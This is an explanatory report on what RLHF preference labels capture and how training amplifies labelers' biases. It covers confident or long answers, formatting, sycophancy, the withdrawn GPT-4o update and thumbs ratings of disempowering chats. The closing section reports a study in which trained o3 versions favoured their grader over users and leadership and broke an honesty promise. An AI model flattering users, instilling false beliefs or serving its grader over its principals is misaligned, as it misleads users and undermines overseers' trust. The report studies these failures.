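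Bystanders value advice that sounds right. Landrum and colleagues gave some participants medical advice that matched common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read advice that was accurate but surprising, such as treating acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Participants found the surprising advice less credible, and the difference was larger for chest pain than for a question about diet. A paid rater who reacted the same way would mark down correct but surprising replies most when the risk to the patient is greatest.

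## What does a preference label record?

A preference label records that a person judged one AI response better than another. In RLHF, developers use these labels to train a reward model, which then scores new responses. Like other measures of approval, a label does not show why the person preferred a response. Researchers have tried to find out what labels mostly record by studying the instructions labelers receive, the reasons they give and the kinds of response they choose.

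### What labelers are asked

HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, contains more than 160,000 pairs of responses. According to Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, its crowdworkers had a very short instruction, which was to select the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. This seems to be about perceived usefulness, but labelers may understand it differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" could mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

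Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, gave labelers much more detailed guidelines. These rank four criteria, from highest to lowest priority: following the instructions in the prompt, correctness, formatting and clarity. When criteria conflict, the higher-ranked one takes priority. Labelers should search the internet if they are unsure whether a response is correct, and they should prefer a response that challenges a false premise in the question. When a question has no definite answer, "the response which expresses uncertainty should be preferred". If two responses are otherwise tied, labelers should choose the shorter one.

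Suppose someone asks whether their café will still be open in ten years. One response says yes, and the other says that nobody can know and lists what the outcome depends on. An HH-RLHF labeler is free to pick the confident response as more helpful. A HelpSteer2-Preference labeler should pick the uncertain one, even if they find it annoying, so the label records the guideline at least as much as the labeler's own reaction. This makes the word "preference" slightly misleading, though the approach is reasonable if developers don't want to teach an AI to satisfy first reactions.

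The rule about uncertainty covers only questions that nobody can answer definitively, not questions that have an answer the AI is unsure of. If two responses both name the right capital of Mauritania and one begins with "I'm not sure, maybe", the rule doesn't apply, and the clarity criterion probably favors the response without the hedge.

Recent studies have drawn on these five datasets, among others.

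| Dataset | Who judged | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Chose the more helpful of two responses |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | Voted between two responses, usually from different models |
| PRISM | Crowdworkers living in dozens of countries | Rated up to four responses to their own message from 1 to 100 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | Chose among four responses |
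| HelpSteer2-Preference | Labelers hired through the company Scale AI | Said which of two responses was better and by how much |

Unlike most paid labelers, Chatbot Arena and PRISM participants judged answers to their own messages. But they too judged them soon after reading, usually before they could have acted on any advice. HelpSteer2-Preference labelers could look up facts, but not whether a plan for confronting a manager would have worked. A label can therefore record whether a response seems credible, but it can hardly record trust in Lee and See's sense, because labelers rarely have anything at stake.

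### One choice for several judgments

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that labelers may differ in how much weight they give to accuracy, conciseness, empathy and tone. Suppose a labeler finds a confident response two points more useful than a hedged one, but two points less credible. If usefulness and credibility count equally, the differences cancel out, and a neater list is enough to decide the choice. If usefulness counts a little more, the labeler chooses the confident response whatever the formatting. The label can be the same in either case. Wang and colleagues did not let labelers call two acceptable responses equal, because they wanted labelers to look harder for differences, so even a trivial difference could decide the label.

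With enough labels, researchers can estimate what usually sways people, but only for qualities that differ between the responses. If both answers in every pair are equally confident, the labels contain no information about whether people like confidence. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this depends on where the responses come from. The PRISM and Community Alignment projects gave people the same instruction for starting conversations, but their labels measure different things. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ a lot in tone and in whether they engage with the question at all. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model that the researchers had told to express diverse values, so they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget travel.

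Researchers can also ask labelers what their choices meant. Wang and colleagues had labelers rate each response's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then choose between the two responses and explain why. The strength of the preference correlated strongly (.90) with the difference in helpfulness ratings. This suggests the choice is closer to perceived usefulness than to anything else they measured, although the same people gave both judgments in one sitting and nobody asked them about trust. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, labelers still consistently preferred one of them 45.5 percent of the time. Either something else decided those cases, or the five-point scale was too coarse to show a small difference in helpfulness.

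A language model sorted the written explanations by topic. Of these explanations, 77.5 percent discussed helpfulness and 61.4 percent discussed correctness or completeness. Only 16 percent discussed how truthful a response was, and 5.9 percent discussed manner, such as whether the response was friendly, polite or persuasive. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the guidelines kept labelers focused on substance. They may be right, but a confident manner can sway people without their knowing it, and labelers who know the criteria also know which reasons sound acceptable.

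### How much factual errors count

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested what goes into an overall score. The researchers collected 900 texts, mostly written by AI models, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition or going off topic. Another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score.

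Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most. False statements and misrepresenting the material in the prompt had much smaller effects. This may not mean that people care little about truth, since a refusal is obvious, while checking a fact takes effort. Crowdworkers agreed closely about which texts were refusals (.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less closely about which contained factual errors (.64). If these crowdworkers missed many errors, the analysis would understate the effect of errors. If the people who scored the texts missed them, the errors could not affect their scores at all. Training on such scores has much the same result whether people fail to notice errors or don't care about them.

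The researchers also included texts that a model had written for a different prompt. They told crowdworkers to judge factual errors regardless of the prompt, but the crowdworkers still marked these texts as less factual. A poor overall impression seems to have affected their answers to a specific question, which is another example of the halo effect. Asking labelers about accuracy separately would therefore not completely isolate it from their overall impression of a text.

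In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied how assertive the texts were by giving the models hidden instructions, such as "Respond in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or instructions to write authoritatively and persuasively. The researchers checked some of the texts for errors and compared their counts with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers counted fewer, perhaps because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

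So raters can overestimate the accuracy of assertive texts and underestimate that of cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated .68 with overall quality scores, although good texts may just sound more assertive. The comparison of error counts warrants caution because the researchers supplied the "expert" counts themselves, knowing what they were testing. They also had to set aside refusals, which made up 3.5 percent of ordinary texts but 24 percent of cautious ones.

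This early evidence comes from models such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2. Newer models may make fewer factual errors, but labelers may find those errors harder to spot.

### Hedges and emphatic certainty

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that labelers did not reward phrases like "I'm 100% certain", even though this might be expected if assertive writing gets better scores. The researchers searched four datasets, including HH-RLHF, for hedges and expressions of strong certainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of rejected texts and 4.47 percent of chosen ones. Expressions of strong certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95 percent against 2.72 percent.

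Direct comparisons gave much the same result. Labelers chose hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones and 8 percent less often than emphatic ones. But they also chose plain texts 9 percent more often than emphatic ones, so emphasis was about as much of a disadvantage as hedging when the alternative was a plain text.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that labelers are biased against uncertainty but not in favor of certainty. That is right about the wording, but a plain statement can also convey confidence. In another of their experiments, 25 people who saw only the opening words of an AI's answers to trivia questions were willing to rely on the answer about 90 percent of the time, whether the opening was plain or emphatic. If a plain answer such as "It's Nouakchott" already sounds sure, labelers who prefer plain statements to hedges are still favoring answers that sound sure.

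The difference is small, however. If the datasets contained equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, about 53 percent of the hedged texts were rejected, compared with the 50 percent expected if labelers were indifferent to hedging. The hedges may not have caused that difference. A model may hedge when it has little to offer, and labelers could have rejected the response for its lack of content. Unlike Kim and colleagues, who studied users, Zhou and colleagues did not compare the same answer with and without a hedge. The datasets they searched are also early, dating from 2023 or before.

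### What newer analyses have found

Movva and colleagues looked for patterns in seven datasets without deciding beforehand what to look for. They trained a small network to break down the difference between two responses into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a response, holding length constant. The table gives some of these estimates in percentage points.

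| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| Reddit comments | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
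| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |

HH-RLHF labelers marked down uncertainty, while PRISM participants marked down definitive opinions. The topics probably explain some of this difference, since the PRISM researchers encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a balanced answer may seem fairer. Even on those subjects, people did not like an AI that declined to say anything of substance. The HH-RLHF result also combines uncertainty with deflection. Saying "I'm not sure" and then answering the question is different from only asking what the user meant, and labelers may mainly have disliked not getting an answer.

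The datasets also differ on refusals. HH-RLHF labelers preferred responses that deflected unethical requests, but in Chatbot Arena a refusal was the biggest disadvantage. When Movva and colleagues read the strongest examples, they found that the refusals were often correct and that the winning response often contained unsafe material. A refusal is of no use to the person who made the request, so these votes may well be honest judgments of usefulness, but a developer would not want to train on them.

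Formatting had a more consistent effect. People generally liked direct, relevant answers with headings or lists. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 48 points, though the researchers estimate that 18 percent of annotators preferred paragraphs.

These results show what correlated with a response being chosen, but they don't establish what caused the choice. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their analysis can't confirm or challenge Hosking and colleagues' finding about factual errors.

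Labels might also reward agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade how much responses validated the user's claims. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more validating in 35.5 percent of pairs and less validating in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, a tie was the most common result.

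Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right and agreeing was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters favored validation by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but disfavored it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Labels can therefore reward sycophancy, but it would be wrong to say that people who compare responses generally choose the flattering one.

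People also don't generally choose the response that sounds most like a person. *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) scored how humanlike a text sounds by using GPT-2, an older language model, to compare how likely the text was to follow "He said" or "She said" rather than "It said". Across more than 400,000 examples from datasets of preferences and chatbot use, people preferred less humanlike responses. In a user study, people felt that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made responses longer and less informative, and they found it misleading when an AI said something like "I can imagine that feeling". Humanlike language may therefore sometimes make responses both less useful and less honest.

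This finding overlaps with the one about hedges. Cheng and colleagues give "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" as a more humanlike answer than plainly stating that Lilongwe is the capital of Malawi. Some of the apparent dislike of humanlike responses could therefore be a dislike of hedging, or the other way around. Also, GPT-4 rather than people supplied the labels in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

Politeness is also separate from sounding human. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which compared the personality traits that labels favor, found a preference for polite responses in the PRISM and MultiPref datasets, but not in general data from Chatbot Arena. People may like courtesy but not want an AI to claim feelings, or they may like courtesy only when it doesn't get in the way of the answer.

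### Would the same person choose the same way again?

All of these analyses assume that a label reflects something stable about the person who gave it, but Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that it always does. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which the same person rated two identical or nearly identical exchanges. In a fifth of these, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One person saw an AI answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another.

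The two cases may have different causes. People probably have no firm opinion about a routine greeting, so a rating of it may mean nothing. The neutral answer about West could reasonably seem balanced or evasive, and the rating may depend on which the person has in mind. The person has reasons for either rating, but neither is a settled preference.

Inconsistent ratings don't necessarily produce inconsistent choices, though. PRISM participants rated up to four responses to the same message. If they used the scale to compare those responses, they might give an ordinary greeting 100 points beside three bad ones and 50 beside three better ones, and rank it sensibly both times.

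Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistencies in people's labels are not always random, so collecting more labels may not average them out. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. These are judgments of harm, so they don't show that inconsistency biases judgments of usefulness or credibility. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

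People also disagree with each other. Wang and colleagues sent each pair of responses to three to five labelers and found only moderate agreement (.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Agreement rose to .88 after the researchers ignored outlying labels and dropped pairs where labelers still disagreed widely or the average preference was near zero.

Some disagreement between labelers may be worth keeping, even though removing noise makes sense for training. Suppose a hedge makes a response seem more honest but less useful. Labelers who care most about honesty would choose that response, and those who want a quick answer would choose the other one. The average preference could then be close to zero, and the pair would be dropped from the dataset. Pairs in which usefulness and trust diverge may be especially likely to be dropped this way.

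### What people say they want and what they reward

Since labels leave people's reasons unclear, developers might ask people what they value in an AI. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what 1,396 PRISM participants said they valued with their ratings of 29,347 AI responses. Before talking to any AI, participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 90 for being helpful and relevant, 89 for being factual and informative, and 81 for being safe.

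Length, which the survey had not mentioned, was the quality most strongly associated with their later ratings. Among responses to the same message, one that was a standard deviation longer received 5.6 more points. Relevance to the message was associated with 3.7 more points, lists or headings with 1.9 more, and the language of refusals with 2.1 fewer. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference (0.05), even though people had said safety was important.

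Chen and colleagues show that whether people seem to know what they want depends on how researchers measure the qualities people say they value. They first used simple measures of the text, such as counting numbers and capitalized words as a sign of factual content. By these measures, people who said a quality was especially important to them did not reward it noticeably more than others did. But when the researchers used other participants' impressions of each model, they found a link. For example, people who cared more than others about factual answers tended to give higher ratings to models that other people perceived as factual.

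This result suggests that people reward the qualities they say they value, as they perceive them, but their perceptions can be wrong. Participants saw longer responses as more factual and informative, much as Steyvers and colleagues' readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations. A person who sincerely wants accuracy could choose the longer response because it looks more accurate and give "factual" as the reason, and their label would then favor length.

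The responses also date from 2023 and had a median length of only 57 words. Adding detail to a 57-word answer is likely to help more than adding it to a 600-word one, so the preference for length may be weaker or even reversed with today's models. Some participants had already asked for shorter answers in other conversations, and they gave length less weight in their ratings.

General statements about what people want from an AI also emphasize different qualities than reasons for particular choices do. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted words related to several themes in PRISM participants' descriptions of what they want and in HelpSteer2 labelers' reasons. Tone came up in 25.5 percent of the PRISM descriptions but only 3.6 percent of the HelpSteer2 reasons, while directness came up in 8.3 percent of the descriptions and 14.2 percent of the reasons. The two groups were different people with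 different tasks, and the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines don't list tone as a criterion, so these differences aren't evidence that anyone changed their mind. They do show that labels collected under one set of guidelines may contain little about qualities that people elsewhere mention unprompted.

### Labelers and reward models

A reward model learns to predict labels, and its predictions can differ from what labelers would choose. Movva and colleagues trained reward models on their seven datasets. The models scored an average of 0.77 at predicting people's choices, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on features that the researchers could describe in words scored 0.67. On average, those features accounted for about two-thirds of the reward models' improvement over guessing, so the models also use patterns that the researchers could not describe.

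Label quality also matters. Wang and colleagues report that reward models built on Llama 3 70B and trained on HH-RLHF were right at most 60 percent of the time on a test of distinguishing great responses from good ones. Similar models trained on HelpSteer2, an earlier set of ratings from the same project, were right more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers attribute the poor result to noise in the HH-RLHF labels, although the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses.

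For hedges, Zhou and colleagues provide a direct look at a reward model, an open one from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by an opening such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The order is roughly that of the labelers' choices, but the gaps look much larger. Reward models commonly convert the gap between two scores into the chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response:

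chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

If this model's scores work that way, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that people would choose the plain opening more than 99 percent of the time. In the datasets, labelers chose hedged texts only 9 percent less often than plain ones.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the model scored openings with no answer after them, while labelers read whole responses in which the hedge was one detail among many. The emphatic openings are better evidence of a difference, because people relied on them as readily as on plain ones, but the model scored them more than three points lower. So a mild preference among labelers can be a poor guide to how strongly a reward model will penalize the same wording.

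## What does training on preferences do to an AI's advice?

Developers use a reward model's scores to change how the AI responds, which can turn a mild preference among labelers into something the AI does nearly every time. The mathematics behind this also shows why developers can't tell from the labels whether people chose a response because it was useful or because they trusted it.

### From choices to rewards

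The formula at the end of the last section, which converts a gap between two scores into a chance of preference, is called the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each response a single number, its reward, and assumes that only the difference between two rewards matters. The curve it describes is a logistic function, which is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a 50 percent chance, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. The formula also works backward:

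reward of A − reward of B = ln(chance of preferring A ÷ chance of preferring B)

If 68 of 100 labelers choose A, the difference in reward is ln(68 ÷ 32), or about 0.75. The labels don't measure the level of either reward, so the difference can be 0.75 whether both responses are terrible or both are excellent.

A reward model applies this to many thousands of pairs at once. It is usually a language model that developers have modified to take a prompt and a response and output a number. They adjust it until its numbers make the labels they collected as likely as possible. For each pair, they penalize the model by the negative natural logarithm of the chance it gave to the labeler's choice. The penalty is 0.11 for a chance of 90 percent and 2.30 for a chance of 10 percent, so confident mistakes receive large penalties.

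Here is an invented example. Someone asks how long it will take to renovate a kitchen. One answer is "seven weeks", and the other is "probably between five and twelve weeks". Suppose labelers find the precise answer 1 point more useful but trust it 0.5 points less, and that usefulness has a weight of 1 in their choice and trust a weight of 0.5. Then

reward difference = (1 × 1) + (0.5 × −0.5) = 0.75

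and about 68 percent of labelers will choose the precise answer.

### From rewards to habits

OpenAI outlines the next step in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The AI writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

With no other constraint, the AI would end up always giving whichever response scores highest. That is risky because a reward model is only reliable for text like the text it learned from, and it may give a high score to something strange that no labeler ever saw. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

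objective = average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over the responses the trained AI gives. β (beta) sets how strong the penalty is.

With only two possible answers, the best solution takes a few lines. Let p be the chance that the trained AI gives the precise answer, q the chance that the starting model gave it, and d the reward difference. Since only differences matter, the cautious answer can have a reward of zero. The objective is then

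p × d − β × [p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))]

At the maximum, a tiny change in p makes no difference to the objective, so its derivative with respect to p is zero:

d − β × [ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) − ln(q ÷ (1 − q))] = 0

Rearranging gives

p ÷ (1 − p) = [q ÷ (1 − q)] × e^(d ÷ β)

So training multiplies the starting odds by e^(d ÷ β). The same holds for any number of responses, because each one's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward ÷ β).

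In the kitchen example, suppose the starting model gave the two answers equally often and β is 0.25. Training raises the odds of the precise answer from 1 to e^3, or about 20, so the trained AI gives it about 95 percent of the time. The table shows why the objective does not favor a higher percentage.

| How often the AI gives the precise answer | Average reward | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
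| 50% | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 68% | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

About a third of the labelers preferred the cautious answer, but the trained AI gives it only one time in twenty. With β at 1, the AI would have matched the labelers and given the precise answer 68 percent of the time. A β of 0.25 raises the labelers' odds to the fourth power, and a smaller β exaggerates their preference further. In early datasets, about 53 percent of hedged texts were the rejected ones. Even that slight bias would turn an even split between hedged and unhedged answers into 62 percent unhedged with a β of 0.25 and 92 percent with a β of 0.05.

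The result also depends on the starting model. If it had given the cautious answer 99 percent of the time, the same training would raise the precise answer's share to only about 17 percent. Real training only approximates this solution, and real responses differ in many ways, not just one. The formula is therefore better for showing the direction of training's effect, and why it can be large, than for predicting how often a particular chatbot will hedge.

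In this example, training has also moved usefulness and trust in opposite directions. It has made the precise answer about 45 percentage points more common, so the average answer is 0.45 points more useful than before and 0.23 points less trusted. A developer who looked only at the reward would see an improvement.

### The same label for different reasons

Labelers could have preferred the precise answer for different reasons. In all three cases below, the same weights give a reward difference of 0.75, so 68 percent of labelers choose the precise answer and the trained AI gives it 95 percent of the time.

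| What labelers think of the precise answer | Usefulness | Trust | Average usefulness after training | Average trust after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More useful but less trustworthy | +1 | −0.5 | +0.45 | −0.23 |
| More useful and equally trustworthy | +0.75 | 0 | +0.34 | 0 |
| No more useful but more trustworthy | 0 | +1.5 | 0 | +0.68 |

The third case is an example of the confidence heuristic. Training makes people trust the AI less in the first case and more in the third, even though the labels are identical in both. Collecting more labels for the same pair wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of 0.75 more exact.

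The weights are hidden as well. If labelers had given trust a weight of 2, the gain in usefulness and the loss of trust would have canceled out. With a weight of 3, the reward difference would be −0.5, so only 38 percent of labelers would choose the precise answer, and the trained AI would give it 12 percent of the time. RLHF therefore strengthens whichever of usefulness or trust has more influence on labelers' choices, along with anything else that influences them, such as length or formatting.

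The model also treats disagreement between people as one person's indecision. A 68 percent preference might mean that everyone wavers, or that 68 percent of people always want a precise answer and 32 percent never do. In the second case, 95 percent of the answers the trained AI gives the minority are the kind they dislike.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to ask labelers about usefulness, trust, and overall preference for many pairs of responses in which usefulness and trust vary independently. They could then estimate how much usefulness and trust each count toward the overall preference.

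### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' approval a larger role in training an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update, released on April 24 and 25, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

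In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account on May 2, it said that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

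This could happen even if every signal stays the same. In a second invented example, suppose a flattering reply scores 0.5 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 1 point higher on the thumbs signal.

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of thumbs signal | Reward difference in favor of flattery | How often the trained AI flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.35 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.10 | 60% |

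The last column again assumes equal starting odds and a β of 0.25. OpenAI has not said what weights it used or how it converted thumbs ratings into scores. But the example shows why a signal that is harmless at a small weight may be harmful at a larger one. Thumbs ratings do contain useful information, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it, partly because some of them measured users' approval again. The company had tested the model with a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, choices between responses and patterns of use with those for the existing model. These users seemed to like the new model. But when a model has been trained to earn thumbs-up ratings, those ratings will tend to improve whether or not its advice does.

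The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard behavior tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favorable test results over their impressions, a decision it later called wrong. It has since said that behavior problems can block a release even when user tests look good.

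This is the clearest public case of approval data contributing to bad advice, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, so it is not known how much the signal contributed. In some cases the memory feature also made sycophancy worse. Users who tried the update approved of it, but it is unclear whether they found its advice more useful, trusted it more or just enjoyed being praised.

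### When people approve of advice that could harm them

Thumbs ratings from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, show more directly what kinds of conversation people approve of. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could "disempower" users, meaning that the AI could leave them with false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or make decisions for them that ought to reflect their own values. In one pattern of the last kind, people had Claude write all their messages to someone they were dating, down to the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying.

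The researchers had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Milder cases were much more common when people sought personal advice. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

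Claude most often risked giving people false beliefs by sycophantically validating what they already thought. The second most common problem was false precision, or making specific claims about things nobody could know. In earlier experiments, people often rewarded both qualities in an adviser, at least until they learned the outcome.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the thumbs-up rate for risky conversations with the rate for all rated conversations. They also looked at conversations with signs that the harm had already happened.

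| Kind of harm | Thumbs-up rate when there was a moderate or severe risk | Thumbs-up rate when there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Higher than average | Higher than average |
| Moral judgments that did not reflect the person's values | Higher than average | Lower than average |
| Actions that did not reflect the person's values | Higher than average | Lower than average |

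In the last column, people seem to withdraw their approval once they see the harm, as Teigen and colleagues' participants did when a narrow forecast turned out wrong. Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers identified harm. For actions and moral judgments, the signs of harm often included regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who write that are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. For false beliefs, the signs included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which people write when they are pleased. The ratings therefore reflect whether people knew they had been harmed, and people who sincerely believe a falsehood don't know.

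Some of these people had canceled subscriptions or ended relationships because of what they had come to believe, and most of them still believed it. If a developer trained an AI on their ratings, the most successful deceptions would count as good advice.

The comparison has other limits. Only some users leave ratings, and those who did rated whole conversations, so the researchers could not see how the same person would have rated a less risky reply. People who confide in a chatbot about a breakup may also give higher ratings than people whose code won't run, whatever advice they get. Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern was consistent across topics, which makes this explanation less likely, but people discussing the same topic could still differ in how generously they rate.

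High ratings from users also don't necessarily become high rewards. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an AI into disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Then they picked the response that the reward model scored highest from either a few responses or many. Picking from more responses imitates stronger training. If the reward model favored disempowering replies, they should have become more common as the number of responses rose.

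These replies became neither much more common nor much less common. Users apparently liked them, but the reward model neither favored nor penalized them. The test was fairly gentle, since choosing the best of 32 responses can make any one response at most 32 times as likely, and full training can go further. The AI that sorted the responses also sometimes classified near-identical replies differently, which could have hidden a modest effect.

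### What else goes into training in late 2026

The derivation above assumes that the labels are the only source of reward, but the leading developers no longer train their models that way. Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that training had moved well beyond human feedback alone, though human feedback still played a central part. Training now often includes examples that AI models generate from a written set of principles, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update already described several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec, and liked by users.

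Rewards can also come from automatic checks. A program can run code against tests, or compare a math answer with the known solution, and give a reward only if the code passes or the answer matches. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs no preference labels, so a confident tone or a neat list can't increase the reward.

How much each of these signals matters probably depends on the kind of advice. A computer can check whether mortgage payments were calculated correctly, but not whether someone should forgive a friend. On personal matters, the reward therefore has to come mostly from people's approval or from another model that applies written principles. Sharma and colleagues also found the most risk on personal matters.

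Adding signals also makes it harder to tell what caused a habit. If a chatbot hedges less than it did a year ago, labelers may have disliked hedges, the principles may have discouraged them, or the chatbot may have become more accurate. Outsiders can't tell which, because developers don't generally publish how much weight they give each signal.

### Learning what the grader wants

An AI trained on checkable rewards may learn to work out what its grader will reward and aim for that, even when the user or the developer wants something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because an AI that aims to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that aims to help the user, as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

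The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with users' preferences. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides. One copy's documents might say that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, while a second copy's documents said the reverse. Between the two copies, a model that serves users should switch to match the users' preferred style, while one that serves the grader should switch in the opposite direction.

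Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier versions did, both when the grader's wishes conflicted with those of users and when they conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and the leadership, the results changed little during training. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of another model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

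A more worrying result came from a task in which the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the work only by breaking that promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
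|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version had already broken its promise close to 87 percent of the time before it read any of these documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior, so its good conduct seems to have depended on what it expected to be rewarded for.

An automated code checker graded the models in these experiments, rather than a person or a reward model trained on preferences, and the public does not use these models. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, but they suggest that in ordinary chat an AI might do what satisfies users, and that it might think about graders mainly in tasks that resemble its training.

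If something similar happened with preference labels, it would go beyond the formula, in which training only makes high-scoring responses more common. A reward-seeking AI could also guess what raters want in situations that no label covered. Suppose its raters followed guidelines like those of HelpSteer2-Preference, which favor uncertainty on questions without a definite answer. The AI might learn to express doubt wherever it expected a rater to look for it, whether or not it had reason to be unsure. People might trust such an AI more, but its hedges would be of little help in deciding which answers to check.

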